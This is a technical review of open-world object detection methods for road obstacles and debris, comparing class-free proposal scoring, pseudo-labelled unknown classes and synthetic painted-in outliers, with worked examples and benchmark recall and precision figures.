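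The reported measures don't count false alarms on empty background, so an engineer can't tell from them how often a car would brake unnecessarily. The evaluation uses the 100 boxes with the highest objectness in each image, but COCO-Open has only about 7.6 labelled objects per photograph. On average, at least 92 of the 100 boxes must therefore be duplicates, background or objects without a label.

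None of the three test sets consists of road images. For driving, Zhang and colleagues show pictures from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, in which NAN-SPOT marks road barriers and a small roadside structure as unknown. They give no counts for these scenes. The detector could also recognize 80 varied classes, far more than a typical driving detector.

The classifier has learned from photographs how large objects usually are and how far they lie from the image edge. A crate 50 metres ahead is a few pixels wide, and such tiny boxes are among those that NAN alone ranked too high. If the classifier has learned to reject them, it could reject the crate too, unless it is retrained on road images with labelled obstacles.

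## Can a detector learn to propose objects of any kind?

NAN-SPOT picks from the boxes that ordinary training happens to leave on unknown objects. Since 2021, several groups have instead trained detectors to rank boxes by class-free objectness, an estimate of how well a box fits an object of any kind. This estimate replaces the usual choice between known classes and background. *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Object Localization Network (OLN), the starting point for most of the later work.

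### Scoring the fit of a box

OLN keeps the two stages of Faster R-CNN but replaces the classifier in each.

In the region proposal network (RPN), a centerness output takes the place of the object-or-background output. Centerness measures how near a grid position lies to the middle of an object. If l, r, t and b are the distances from the position to the left, right, top and bottom sides of the annotated box, then

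centerness = √( min(l, r)/max(l, r) × min(t, b)/max(t, b) ).

For an annotated car 120 pixels wide and 80 high, the target is 1 at the centre. At a position 30 pixels from the left side and halfway up, it is √(30/90 × 40/40) = 0.58. Near a corner, 6 pixels from the left side and 8 from the top, it is √(6/114 × 8/72) = 0.08.

OLN's second stage predicts the IoU between its own refined box and the annotated box. The centerness and IoU outputs both learn from the absolute difference between prediction and target. At test time, a box's score is the geometric mean of the two outputs. A crate with 0.70 for centerness and 0.80 for IoU scores √(0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.75. OLN does not classify objects, so an engineer who wants class names has to add a classifier back.

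The choice of training examples matters as much as the targets. Kim and colleagues train the centerness output on 256 anchors per image, all of which overlap an annotated box with an IoU above 0.3, and no background anchors. An anchor on an unlabelled crate that stands alone overlaps no annotated box, so it is never sampled and produces no gradient. Training therefore stops lowering the crate's score, but doesn't raise it either. The score depends on whether the cues the network learned on cars and people, such as where an outline ends, carry over to crates.

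The network also gets little training on bare road. An anchor that has an IoU of 0.3 with a labelled box of equal size shares only 46% of its area with that box, so over half of the anchor may lie on the road beside a car. Training therefore includes road next to labelled objects, but it does not constrain the network's output on an empty lane.

### Recall on classes held out of training

Kim and colleagues trained OLN on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes in COCO and measured average recall on the other 60 classes. Boxes on trained classes did not count towards the box limit. Average recall is higher when boxes fit objects more closely. An object whose best box has an IoU of 0.72 counts as found at five of the ten IoU thresholds, so it contributes one half.

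As an illustration, the last column of the table gives the expected number of held-out objects that OLN would cover, by this averaged measure, in a photograph with five such objects.

| Boxes kept per image | Faster R-CNN, average recall (%) | OLN, average recall (%) | OLN, objects covered out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.7 | 17.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 2.3 |

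OLN's relative lead is largest when few boxes are allowed, and at 1,000 boxes it is under three points. Guided Anchoring, a more elaborate RPN that still classifies, reached 46.7 at 1,000 boxes, ahead of OLN. Ordinary training leaves many usable boxes on unfamiliar objects but ranks them low. OLN mostly corrects the ranking, which is a real gain for a system that passes on only 100 boxes.

To test why OLN works, Kim and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN the locations of the held-out objects and excluded them from its background examples. Recall at 100 boxes rose from 25.5 to 28.7, which closes less than half of the gap to OLN. Bui and colleagues similarly found that leaving suspicious anchors out of the loss recovers only part of the lost coverage. The rest of the gap to OLN could come from objects outside COCO's 80 classes, which stayed in the background sample, or from the classifier itself.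 When Kim and colleagues added a classifier to OLN, recall fell to 27.3 with the classifier in the second stage, 26.8 in the first, and 26.5 in both. The classifier's score also affected the final ranking in these tests, so the drop reflects its effect on both the features and the order of the boxes.

### Putting some classification back

A driving system needs to know which boxes are pedestrians, so the drop in recall from adding a classifier matters. Konan, Liang and Yin (2022), in *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals*, expected a smaller drop in FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts class and box position in separate branches. They replaced its objectness score with a predicted IoU. On the same 60 held-out classes, recall at 100 boxes was 30.2 without a classifier and 26.9 with one trained alongside.

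They then tried unknown-object masking, which uses the objectness output to find likely unlabelled objects. When a position outside the annotated boxes has a predicted objectness above 0.95, the method leaves it out of the classifier's background loss. Recall rose to 27.8, and average precision on the trained classes rose from 46.0 to 46.2. On LVIS, a photograph collection with 1,203 classes, masking made almost no difference (39.3 without it and 39.2 with it, at 300 boxes). Konan and colleagues had expected a gain because LVIS has many unlabelled objects.

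I don't expect the mask to help much on a road either, because it protects only objects to which the network already gives a very high objectness score. A crate with a score of 0.75 would still be a background example.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Trained Proposal Networks for the Open World*, let the engineer choose how much classification to use. They later renamed the method Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks. Both stages have a classification output and a fit output, and a setting λ between 0 and 1 weights them in the loss and in the score:

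score = λ × classification + (1 − λ) × fit.

Suppose a crate gets 0.10 for classification and 0.75 for fit, and a car gets 0.95 and 0.80. With λ = 0, their scores are 0.75 and 0.80, so the crate scores almost as high as the car. With λ = 0.5, the crate scores 0.43 and the car 0.88.

The measurements show the same trade-off. After training on the VOC classes, recall at 100 boxes was 38.9 on held-out classes and 58.9 on trained ones with λ = 0, compared with 29.6 and 62.8 with λ = 0.5. Inkawhich and colleagues measured 33.2 for OLN on the held-out classes, so their best setting added 5.7 points. Their method also retrains on its own most confident boxes and uses stronger image augmentation, so fit scores alone don't explain this gain.

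### One Gaussian for all objects

Zohar, Wang and Yeung (2022), in *PROB*, used the Mahalanobis distance to find objects rather than to judge them. Their detector is a Deformable DETR with 100 queries, each of which yields a vector q of 256 numbers. PROB fits a single Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to the vectors of all queries and computes

objectness = exp(−(q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ)).

A query at a squared distance of 0.2 from the mean has an objectness of 0.82, and one at a squared distance of 2 has 0.14. PROB multiplies the objectness by each class probability. Training alternates between updating the mean and covariance and pulling the queries that match annotated objects towards the mean. It does not push the unmatched queries away, so the objectness loss does not penalize a query for detecting an unlabelled crate. The ordinary classification loss still applies to the other outputs.

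In PROB, a long distance to the shared mean therefore indicates that there is no object, whereas in a density monitor, a long distance to the nearest class mean indicates an unknown object. The two distances can be used together to find unknown objects. In the earlier toy example, the car mean was (4, 1) and the pedestrian mean was (1, 4). A crate at (2.5, 2.5) has a squared distance of 11.25 to both, so the monitor would flag it as unknown. If the shared mean also lay at (2.5, 2.5), PROB would rate the crate as a very typical object.

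Zohar and colleagues tested PROB on a common benchmark for open-world detection. The detector first learns the 20 VOC classes and must report objects of the other 60 COCO classes as unknown. Each later round adds 20 classes to those it learns. PROB's unknown recall in the first three rounds was 19.4%, 17.4% and 19.6%, compared with 7.5%, 6.2% and 5.7% for OW-DETR, the previous transformer method. A Deformable DETR trained with labels for the unknown classes reached 31.6%, 40.5% and 42.6%, which Zohar and colleagues list as an upper bound.

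That bound holds only for one kind of detector. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* introduces OW-RCNN, which adds centerness and IoU outputs to Faster R-CNN and keeps its classifier. OW-RCNN reached 37.7%, 39.9% and 43.0% on the same benchmark, exceeding the bound in two of the three rounds.

### Does proposal recall cap everything later?

Inkawhich and colleagues argue that proposal recall limits every later stage, which is the same limit the boxed share sets. The second stage can sometimes shift a poor proposal onto a nearby object, but this is a small exception. It is harder to tell whether current systems come close to that limit or lose most objects in later stages.

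OW-RCNN uses both class-free outputs and a density score, so their contributions can be compared. After classification, it uses Gaussian mixtures like those of Miller and colleagues to relabel unlikely detections as unknown. In the first round, the class-free outputs raised unknown recall from 0 to 37.6%, and the density score raised it to 37.7%. In the second round, the density score added half a percentage point.

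The starting value of 0 exaggerates the effect of the class-free outputs, because a plain Faster R-CNN cannot report an object as unknown. A fairer baseline in the same paper, which treats every detection with a confidence below 0.2 as unknown, reached 17.9%, and the class-free outputs roughly doubled that. The density score could change only detections with a class score below 0.5, which limited its role, but it reduced the number of unknown objects reported as known from 7,061 to 6,957. Even allowing for that limit, improving the boxes helped far more here than judging them better.

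*Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Openset R-CNN. Its proposal network follows OLN, using centerness and then IoU. The detector then maps each proposal to a vector of 256 numbers and measures its distance to a learned centre for each known class. If even the nearest centre is too far away, it reports an unknown object. This distance is similar to the one in a density monitor, but training shapes the vector space to keep each class compact and separate from the others.

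Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately on GraspNet, a set of images of objects for robots to grasp, with 28 known classes. Its labels are complete, so average precision on unknown objects is meaningful.

| Proposals | Distance to class centres | Average precision, unknown objects | Unknown objects reported as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RPN | No | 0 | 254,027 |
| Class-free | No | 0 | 236,594 |
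| Ordinary RPN | Yes | 37.3 | 69,339 |
| Class-free | Yes | 49.3 | 53,047 |

Better proposals alone gained almost nothing, because the detector had no way to call anything unknown. The distance score alone gained a lot, because the ordinary proposals already covered many of the objects. Replacing those proposals while keeping the same kind of score added another 12 points, so the proposals had still been limiting the result. A distance score would have much less room to help with the driving Faster R-CNN that Montoya and colleagues tested, which boxed very few unknown objects.

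Better proposals don't always help. Zohar and colleagues cite a test in which adding OLN's score directly to ORE, an earlier open-world detector, lowered unknown recall by 70%. Their full method, which also used a fit score, did better than OW-DETR. The benefit seems to depend a good deal on how the rest of the system uses the score.

### What extra recall costs in false alarms

Most of the results above are recall figures, and recall can rise even when a detector gets worse. When Zohar and colleagues switched off the step that pulls matched queries towards the mean, unknown recall rose from 19.4% to 21.1%, but mean average precision on the known classes fell from 59.5 to 39.3. Without that step the objectness was essentially random, and the detector reported many patches of background as unknown objects.

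*Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* also compares PROB with a simple baseline, an ordinary Faster R-CNN with a cut-off of 0.2. The baseline had nearly the same unknown recall as PROB (17.9% against 19.4%) and slightly higher precision on known classes (61.5 against 59.5), and it mistook fewer unknown objects for known ones (3,925 against 5,195). The detectors differ in design, so this doesn't show that PROB's Gaussian is useless, but it does show how much of the recall can come from low-confidence boxes.

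To measure precision without the problem of unlabelled objects, Kim and colleagues labelled every object in 109 frames from RoboNet, a collection of robot videos, and cropped each frame to the bin that held the objects. OLN, trained on COCO, had an average precision of 24.6 there, against 10.7 for Faster R-CNN. On small objects the figures were 20.9 and 7.6. So a class-free score can rank real objects above background better than a classifier does, at least in a bin full of objects, and higher recall need not bring more false alarms.

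Precision is harder to achieve on a road than in the RoboNet frames, which have about 12 objects each, because a typical stretch of lane has no debris at all. If a system forwards 100 boxes per frame and 20 of them cover known objects, the other 80 cover neither known objects nor debris in nearly every frame. OW-RCNN mistakenly marks parts of objects, such as legs and eyes, and patches of noisy background. OLN likewise boxed the handle and the head of a brush as two objects. On a road, the corresponding errors would be boxes on car wheels, road markings, shadows and manhole covers, and a density monitor could well flag all of these as unusual.

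### Showing the network what is not an object

The newest result on class-free proposals addresses this weakness. In *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue that OLN wastes information by ignoring background. Their method, BOWL, adds background examples to OLN's training, but only from regions that are very unlikely to contain an unlabelled object.

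BOWL finds non-object regions by looking for repetition. It cuts a set of unlabelled images into square patches and computes a feature vector for each with DINO, a network trained on images without class labels. Going through the patches one by one, it adds a patch to a list of examples if its cosine similarity to everything on the list is below a limit. It also counts how often each example is the closest match to a patch. Singh and colleagues observe that the most common patches almost always show backgrounds such as sky, grass, concrete, brick and white walls, so BOWL keeps only the examples with the highest counts. During OLN-style training, it treats an anchor as a non-object if its content closely resembles one of these examples. Regions that resemble neither a labelled object nor a common background still stay out of the loss.

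After training on the 20 VOC classes, BOWL scored 4.0 points higher in average recall at 100 boxes on the other COCO classes than the earlier methods it was compared with. When Singh and colleagues trained it on COCO and tested it on ADE20K, a collection of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, the gain was 2.0 points.

The idea suits roads in one respect, because asphalt is common and would probably be on the list. Training would then lower the score of an empty lane, which OLN's training does not do. But it could also lower the score of a dark tyre that resembles asphalt. If an engineer built the list from driving images, patches of car bodywork might be common enough to count as background too, and an unlabelled trailer might then score low. Singh and colleagues intend the list to be built once and reused, which would avoid some of this.

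### Held-out photographs and road debris

By the mid-2020s, average recall at 100 boxes on the 60 held-out COCO classes had risen from about 25 for Faster R-CNN to about 39 for the best setting of Inkawhich and colleagues, and BOWL improved further on its own baselines. These figures come from photographs. The class-free methods have also been tried on robot images, and Inkawhich and colleagues tried them on satellite images of ships, but none of the recall figures in this section comes from a camera on a car.

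The share of unknown objects a detector finds depends heavily on the test. With the VOC classes as known, Openset R-CNN found 53.7% of the unknown objects in a set of images with 20 unknown classes, 31.9% in the version with the most unknown classes, and 22.2% on the open-world benchmark.

They also depend on how varied the training classes are. Inkawhich and colleagues trained the same detectors on four sets of COCO classes and measured average recall at 100 boxes on the classes left out of each set.

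| Classes used in training | Faster R-CNN | OLN | Inkawhich and colleagues, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 COCO classes | 36.0 | 44.8 | 45.9 |
| 20 VOC classes | 25.1 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Five VOC classes | 20.7 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Animals only | 13.5 | 16.4 | 24.9 |

OLN's lead over Faster R-CNN shrinks from 8.8 points to 2.9 as the training classes narrow. The left-out classes also change from row to row, and the number of training images falls from 104,000 to 24,000, so the narrower range of classes isn't the only cause. Still, a detector trained on the ten road classes of BDD100K is probably closer to the bottom row of this table than the top row.

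The VOC classes, by contrast, include animals, vehicles and household objects, so a held-out giraffe or refrigerator has relatives among them. Inkawhich and colleagues call this test fairly optimistic for that reason. Zohar and colleagues also tested PROB on a second version of the open-world benchmark, which keeps whole groups such as animals and vehicles apart. Its unknown recall there was 17.6%, 22.3% and 24.8% in the three rounds, not clearly worse than on the mixed version. This suggests that having related classes in training doesn't help much, but the two versions also differ in how many classes the detector knows at each round, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

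The ship test is perhaps the closest to a useful road case. With only warships in training, the recall of civilian ships, averaged over different numbers of boxes, was 11.8 for Faster R-CNN, 23.0 for OLN and 29.0 for the method of Inkawhich and colleagues. An unfamiliar vehicle, such as a street sweeper, is related in a similar way to the cars and lorries in a driving dataset, and class-free training might help a good deal in detecting it. Debris is less like those vehicles. A box can fit the outline of a mattress or a crate, but spilt gravel, a loose cable or a strip of tyre tread lying flat has no clear edge or centre, so centerness and IoU, learned on cars, may be of very little use for finding it.

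## Can a detector learn an "unknown" class from unlabelled or synthetic objects?

A class-free proposal can put a box around a crate, but the system must still report the crate as an obstacle. One way to do this is to add an "unknown" class to the detector and train it on examples. The detector would then output a box for the crate, and a density score could be applied to it. The hard part is finding examples. Some researchers take them from the unlabelled parts of the training images, and others bring in objects from elsewhere or paint them into street scenes.

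### How ORE labels its own examples

ORE, the detector introduced in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, takes its examples of unknown objects from the training images. It is a Faster R-CNN, so its region proposal network (RPN) gives every proposal an objectness score. During training, ORE takes the proposals that overlap no annotated box and labels the k with the highest objectness as "unknown". These are pseudo-labels, meaning that an algorithm assigns them instead of a person. The RPN has one objectness output for all classes, so a high score away from every annotated box may mean that the annotators skipped an object.

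The pseudo-labels feed a training step called contrastive clustering, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. ORE keeps a prototype for each known class and one for "unknown", each an average of that class's recent feature vectors. For a feature vector f of class c, the loss is

loss = D(f, p_c) + Σ over i ≠ c of max(0, Δ − D(f, p_i)),

where D is a distance, p_i is the prototype of class i and Δ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 5, and a pseudo-labelled crate lies 3 from the unknown prototype, 4 from the car prototype and 7 from the pedestrian prototype. The loss is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Training moves the crate towards the unknown prototype and away from the car prototype, while the pedestrian prototype is already far enough away.

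At test time, ORE computes an energy from the class outputs g_i:

E = −T log Σ_i exp(g_i / T).

With T = 1 and three known classes, a car with outputs 5, 1 and 0 has an energy of −5.0, and a crate with outputs 1, 0.5 and 0 has an energy of −1.7. Known objects tend to have low energies because at least one output is high. ORE fits a skewed curve (a Weibull distribution) to the energies of known objects in a validation set and another to those of unknown objects. It labels a box unknown if the second curve gives the higher density at the box's energy.

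After training on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, ORE reported 8,234 unknown objects as known, against 13,396 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, with almost the same accuracy on known classes. A detector trained with labels for all the unknown objects still made 7,080 of these errors. Pseudo-labels and the energy decision each left more than 12,000 errors when used alone. Using both left 9,011, and adding clustering reduced the number to 8,234.

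These counts include only unknown objects that were misclassified, not those that were ignored. In *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022) also object that ORE fitted the curves for its energy step on validation images in which people had labelled the unknown objects. A deployed system would not have these labels, and they call the resulting gains misleading. Later comparisons leave the energy step out for this reason.

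### The proposal network supplies its own labels

ORE takes its pseudo-labels from the RPN, which is trained to treat anchors on unlabelled crates as negative examples. If this training lowers a crate's objectness score enough to keep it out of the top k, the crate never becomes an "unknown" example. The objects that do reach the top k tend to resemble known classes, as an unlabelled trailer does. The detector therefore learns "unknown" mostly from objects it was already likely to find.

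In *OW-DAR*, Ye, Xi and Luo (2026) describe a "known-class prior bias" that makes the detector ignore unknown objects that differ a lot from the known classes and misclassify those that look similar. In one of their photographs, ORE misses a clearly visible skateboard. They attribute the miss to the skateboard's low similarity to known classes such as person.

Pseudo-labels can also only come from objects that appear in the training images. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* opens with the example of a car trained for the city that meets a wild animal on a country road. If no training image contains such an animal, no rule for choosing proposals can give it a pseudo-label, although what the detector learned from other unlabelled objects may still help detect it.

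### Confirming or relabelling the candidates

Zhao and colleagues check each candidate against another source of proposals. They use Selective Search, whose hand-written rules take nothing from the known classes. A candidate keeps its objectness score if its IoU with some Selective Search box exceeds 0.7, and otherwise its score drops to 0. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Proposal away from any annotated box | Objectness from the RPN | Selective Search agrees | Score after the check |
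|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled trailer | 0.85 | yes | 0.85 |
| Reflection in a shop window | 0.72 | no | 0 |
| Wooden crate | 0.35 | yes | 0.35 |
| Flat tyre | 0.05 | yes | 0.05 |

If the method labels the top two, ORE's rule picks the trailer and the reflection, and the check replaces the reflection with the crate. The tyre stays unlabelled even though Selective Search found it, because the check multiplies the RPN's score by 1 or 0 and so cannot raise it. Selective Search would probably also confirm some non-objects, such as a white arrow painted on the road.

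Zhao and colleagues then train the RPN on the confirmed boxes by relabelling the anchors that produced them as foreground. In the example, this teaches the RPN to treat the crate as foreground instead of background, but the tyre remains a negative example.

They also propose two measures, unknown detection recall and unknown detection precision, which correspond to the boxed share and the flagged share. Reporting both shows whether a method boxed more unknown objects or only flagged more of the ones it boxed.

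The method in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, UNKAD, uses the fact that Faster R-CNN can be trained in four alternating steps: the RPN, the classifier, the RPN again and the classifier again. After each RPN step, UNKAD computes a threshold

τ = μ + σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the objectness scores of regions on annotated objects. A region with a score above τ and an IoU of at most 0.3 with every annotated box becomes an "unknown" example for the classifier. In the third step, the RPN also trains on these examples.

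The threshold is high. If four regions on labelled cars have raw scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3.5, the standard deviation is 1.12 and τ is 4.62, so an unlabelled object must score higher than three of the four regions. This should keep out most empty background, but it also limits the examples to objects that already get very high RPN scores. Everything below the threshold is still treated as background when the RPN trains again.

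At test time, UNKAD reports a region as unknown if the unknown class scores highest, or if background scores highest but the objectness is above τ. The second rule produces boxes for some regions that an ordinary detector would discard. UNKAD would still miss the crate from the earlier example, which has an objectness of 0.35.

### Cues that depend less on the known classes

Liu and colleagues avoid pseudo-labels because they often mark non-objects as unknown, which lowers precision. Their detector, UN-DETR, learns an "instance presence score" from queries matched to labelled objects. The training target is a weighted sum of how well the query's box fits the object and the total probability of all known classes. In their visualisations, signals from the class outputs mainly separated objects from background, while signals from the box positions mainly separated objects from one another.

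The labels still cover only known objects, and a target based partly on known-class probability could favour objects that resemble them. To help the detector recognise a wider range of objects, Liu and colleagues first pretrain it without class labels, using Selective Search.

Ye and colleagues look for a cue in how hard a region is to reconstruct. Their detector, OW-DAR, is also a Faster R-CNN. It hides random elements of the feature map, and a small network tries to rebuild the original from what remains. Plain, repetitive regions such as sky are easy to rebuild, while regions with varied structure leave larger errors. OW-DAR averages the error ẽ inside each Selective Search box and trains the network with the loss

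exp(−αẽ) × ẽ².

With α = 1, errors of 1, 2 and 5 contribute 0.37, 0.54 and 0.17, so a few extreme values cannot dominate training. OW-DAR then fits one Weibull curve to the foreground errors and another to the background errors. Each region gets a soft label for the degree to which it counts as an unknown object. To compute the label, OW-DAR divides the foreground density by the sum of both densities and raises the result to a power γ. If the foreground density is 0.6, the background density is 0.2 and γ is 2, the label is 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

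The figures below are for the version of the open-world benchmark that keeps whole groups of classes apart. SAM is a large pretrained model that outlines objects of any kind.

| Method | Cue for unknown objects | Unknown recall (%), rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ORE without the energy step | Objectness from the RPN | 1.5 / 3.9 / 3.6 |
| OW-DETR | Strong attention responses | 5.7 / 6.2 / 6.9 |
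| PROB | One Gaussian for all objects | 17.6 / 22.3 / 24.8 |
| MEPU-SS | Reconstruction error | 33.3 / 34.2 / 33.6 |
| OW-DAR | Masked reconstruction error | 52.1 / 51.6 / 50.2 |
| PROB with SAM | Gaussian and SAM | 46.8 / 48.0 / 45.6 |
| OW-DAR with SAM | Masked reconstruction error and SAM | 54.0 / 53.2 / 51.6 |

(Elsewhere Ye and colleagues give 50.8 for OW-DAR in the second round.) ORE's recall of 1.5% in the first round fits the circularity argument, although the methods differ in many other ways. The largest gains came with cues from outside the known classes. Adding SAM to PROB raised recall from 17.6% to 46.8%, but it also raised the number of unknown objects misreported as known from 2,014 to 6,109. OW-DAR reached its recall with only 1,352 such errors and without losing accuracy on known classes. Ye and colleagues claim a gain of 18.8 points, which is the difference from MEPU-SS.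 Without SAM, OW-DAR gains 4.1 points over SGROD, the best earlier method that uses a large pretrained model.

None of these measures counts alarms on empty background, so a detector could box every bush and shop sign without losing recall. Ye and colleagues note that complex or partly hidden background can also give high reconstruction errors. On a road, foliage, fences and patterned paving might produce many such alarms, while a flat tyre on asphalt could be about as easy to reconstruct as the asphalt.

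The benchmark also suits methods that look for unlabelled objects in the training images because, as *Towards Open World Object Detection* points out, those images already contain many unknown classes. If a detector learns from unlabelled kites during training, finding kites in the test is weaker evidence that it can detect new objects than finding a mattress it has never seen.

### Borrowing objects from other photographs

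Labelled unknown objects can also come from outside the driving data. *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) trains YOLOX, a fast one-stage detector, on Cityscapes or BDD100K street images with eight known classes, and on photographs from COCO or LVIS. An object in those photographs that belongs to a driving class keeps that class, and every other object is labelled "unknown".

Each training image is a mosaic of four images, two of which come from COCO or LVIS. A further step blends the mosaic with a street image so that the detector can't learn to associate unknown objects with non-street scenes. Schmarje and colleagues also weighted the unknown class ten times as heavily as most of the known classes.

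To avoid tying the detector to the particular objects in COCO and LVIS, UNCOVER adds an output called occupancy, the share of a predicted box that lies on annotated objects of any class. Suppose a predicted box of 5,000 pixels overlaps one car by 2,000 pixels and another by 1,500, giving an occupancy of 0.70. If each car's own box has 6,000 pixels, the predicted box's highest IoU with either car is only 2,000/9,000 = 0.22. Occupancy can therefore be high even when the box fits no single object well. At test time, UNCOVER also reports a box with a very low class score as unknown if its occupancy is at least 0.01.

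They measured the share of unknown objects that the 100 best unknown boxes in an image covered, at an IoU of 0.5. With Cityscapes as the driving data and LVIS as the other source, the results were:

| Test set | Unknown objects | Recall with YOLOX's own objectness | Recall with occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Bins, bags, buggies, trailers, caravans | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| BDD100K | Traffic signs and lights | 39.4% | 39.4% |
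| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Lost cargo and similar objects | 48.6% | 58.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Anomaly | Large unusual objects | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Obstacle | Obstacles on the road | 75.6% | 77.8% |

UNCOVER processed about 26 images a second, compared with about 3 for RPL, a method that scores every pixel. RPL found more objects on three of the four sets on which both were tested. The percentages on the Anomaly set are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests it has about 16 objects, so one object would change the result by about six points.

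Schmarje and colleagues attribute the low Cityscapes figure to the small and partly hidden objects there. Training may also have contributed, because the Cityscapes training images also contain unlabelled bins and bags. The detector could therefore learn "unknown" from LVIS while learning "background" from real street objects.

False alarms are hard to judge when 100 unknown boxes are allowed per image, so they also measured false alarms on the road surface, where they knew every object. Shadows, drawings and road markings caused some of these. A filter based on the depth map removed part of them, because depth changes steadily across flat road but little across an upright object. It lowered the false-positive rate by 23% on Cityscapes and 25% on Fishyscapes without reducing recall. The filter could also remove real objects that lie flat on the road.

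Schmarje and colleagues also point out that many COCO objects, such as accessories, have little to do with traffic.

### Painting objects into street scenes

The image generators now available make it possible to put unknown objects straight into the street. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, built their examples in three steps:

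1. They asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene and got 90 kinds, among them crates, tyres, sofas, deer and penguins.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, painted one of these over a labelled object or onto a free stretch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, looked for the new object and drew a tight box around it.

The last step also catches failed replacements. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, the generator sometimes paints another car. This happened with 1,307 of the 9,952 cars that Ilyas and colleagues tried to replace. They restored the original image in these cases, which raised average precision on cars from 51.0 to 54.7. They also dropped boxes in which the generator had painted nothing.

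Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned existing detectors on 10,702 street images from the NuImages collection, with 82,197 known objects in seven classes and 15,604 painted-in objects. They added an eighth class for unknown objects. A painted-in crate trains both the box and the class output exactly as a labelled car does. VOS, the method of Du and colleagues, trains only the decision about a box that already exists.

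The study compared three detectors trained on the same real data. One had only known classes, and any box it drew on an unknown object counted as a hit, whatever class it reported. Its recall is therefore the share of unknown objects that got a box, which is the highest recall a density score could reach on that detector.

| Test set | Labelled unknown objects | Known classes only: found / false boxes | VOS: found / false boxes | Painted unknowns: found / false boxes |
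|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |

On RoadObstacle, which shows obstacles on the road ahead, the ordinary detector boxed about 25% of the objects, so even a perfect density estimate could not have flagged more than that. The detector trained with painted unknowns found 85%. On LostAndFound, the figures were 29% and 65%. These results are much better evidence about roads than those from photographs of cakes and giraffes, and they show that training can greatly raise the share of objects that get boxed.

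The result was different on RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs, where the ordinary detector boxed 61% of the objects and the detector trained with painted objects boxed 57%. Training reduced the number of false boxes, but the comparison probably overstates this improvement. Every box from the ordinary detector counted as "unknown", so its false boxes may include correct detections of cars.

About half of the new detector's "unknown" boxes on RoadObstacle and two thirds on LostAndFound were false. A density score could in principle check these extra boxes, but Ilyas and colleagues did not test this.

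On the OoDIS benchmark, which scores unknown objects individually, the best versions reached an average precision of 57.6 on RoadObstacle, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly and 39.2 on Fishyscapes. The previous best method, which gave text prompts to a detector like Grounding DINO, scored 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7. One detector's average precision on known classes fell from 40.8 to 38.8, with the largest losses for bicycles and trailers, which are rare and had been partly replaced by the painting.

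Accurate boxes mattered more than the number of painted objects. Using a quarter of the objects gave an average precision of 46.4 on RoadObstacle, compared with 48.7 using all of them and 12.0 using none. Without the tight boxes from Grounding DINO, average precision fell from 46.9 to 1.3.

### Objects unlike the painted ones

Of the 90 kinds of painted object, 20 also occur in the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 and trained again. As a control, they instead removed 20 others that appear in no test set. The table gives average precision.

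| Detector and training objects | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR, all 90 kinds | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| DINO-DETR, without the 20 test kinds | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| DINO-DETR, without 20 other kinds | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO, all 90 kinds | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Grounding DINO, without the 20 test kinds | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Grounding DINO, without 20 other kinds | 27.7 | 25.1 |

Removing kinds of object that appear in the tests hurt performance about as much as removing kinds that do not, so the detectors do not seem to depend on having seen the same objects. DINO-DETR's drop of 1.5 points on LostAndFound is close to the standard deviation of 1.2 between repeated training runs.

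This is encouraging, but the remaining 70 kinds still include many relatives of the removed ones. For example, a detector that has lost one animal can still learn from a dozen others. Both detectors also started from weights trained on large labelled photograph collections, and DINO-DETR's came from COCO, which labels sheep, dogs and suitcases. None of the 90 kinds resembles spilt gravel or a loose cable.

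The detectors also struggled with small objects in unfamiliar scenes. On RoadAnomaly, DINO-DETR's average precision was 60.9 on large objects and 3.7 on small ones. On RoadObstacle, where the view is closer to that of the training images, it was 76.3 on large objects and 38.7 on small ones.

More training made the detector worse on the unknown class but more accurate on known classes. Average precision on LostAndFound fell from 36.1 after the first pass over the data to 27.5 after the fourth. Stopping training when the known classes are at their best would therefore lose part of the gain on the unknown class. Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings using results on three of the test sets, so the published figures may be a little optimistic for new roads.

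Another of their experiments measured how unlabelled objects affect the unknown class. They left the 2,741 painted objects of the 20 test kinds in the images without labels. On RoadAnomaly, DINO-DETR lost 6.0 points of average precision and Grounding DINO lost 9.2. Removing the same objects from the images had lowered average precision by only 0.2 and 0.9 points. This is strong evidence that missing labels teach a detector to ignore objects.

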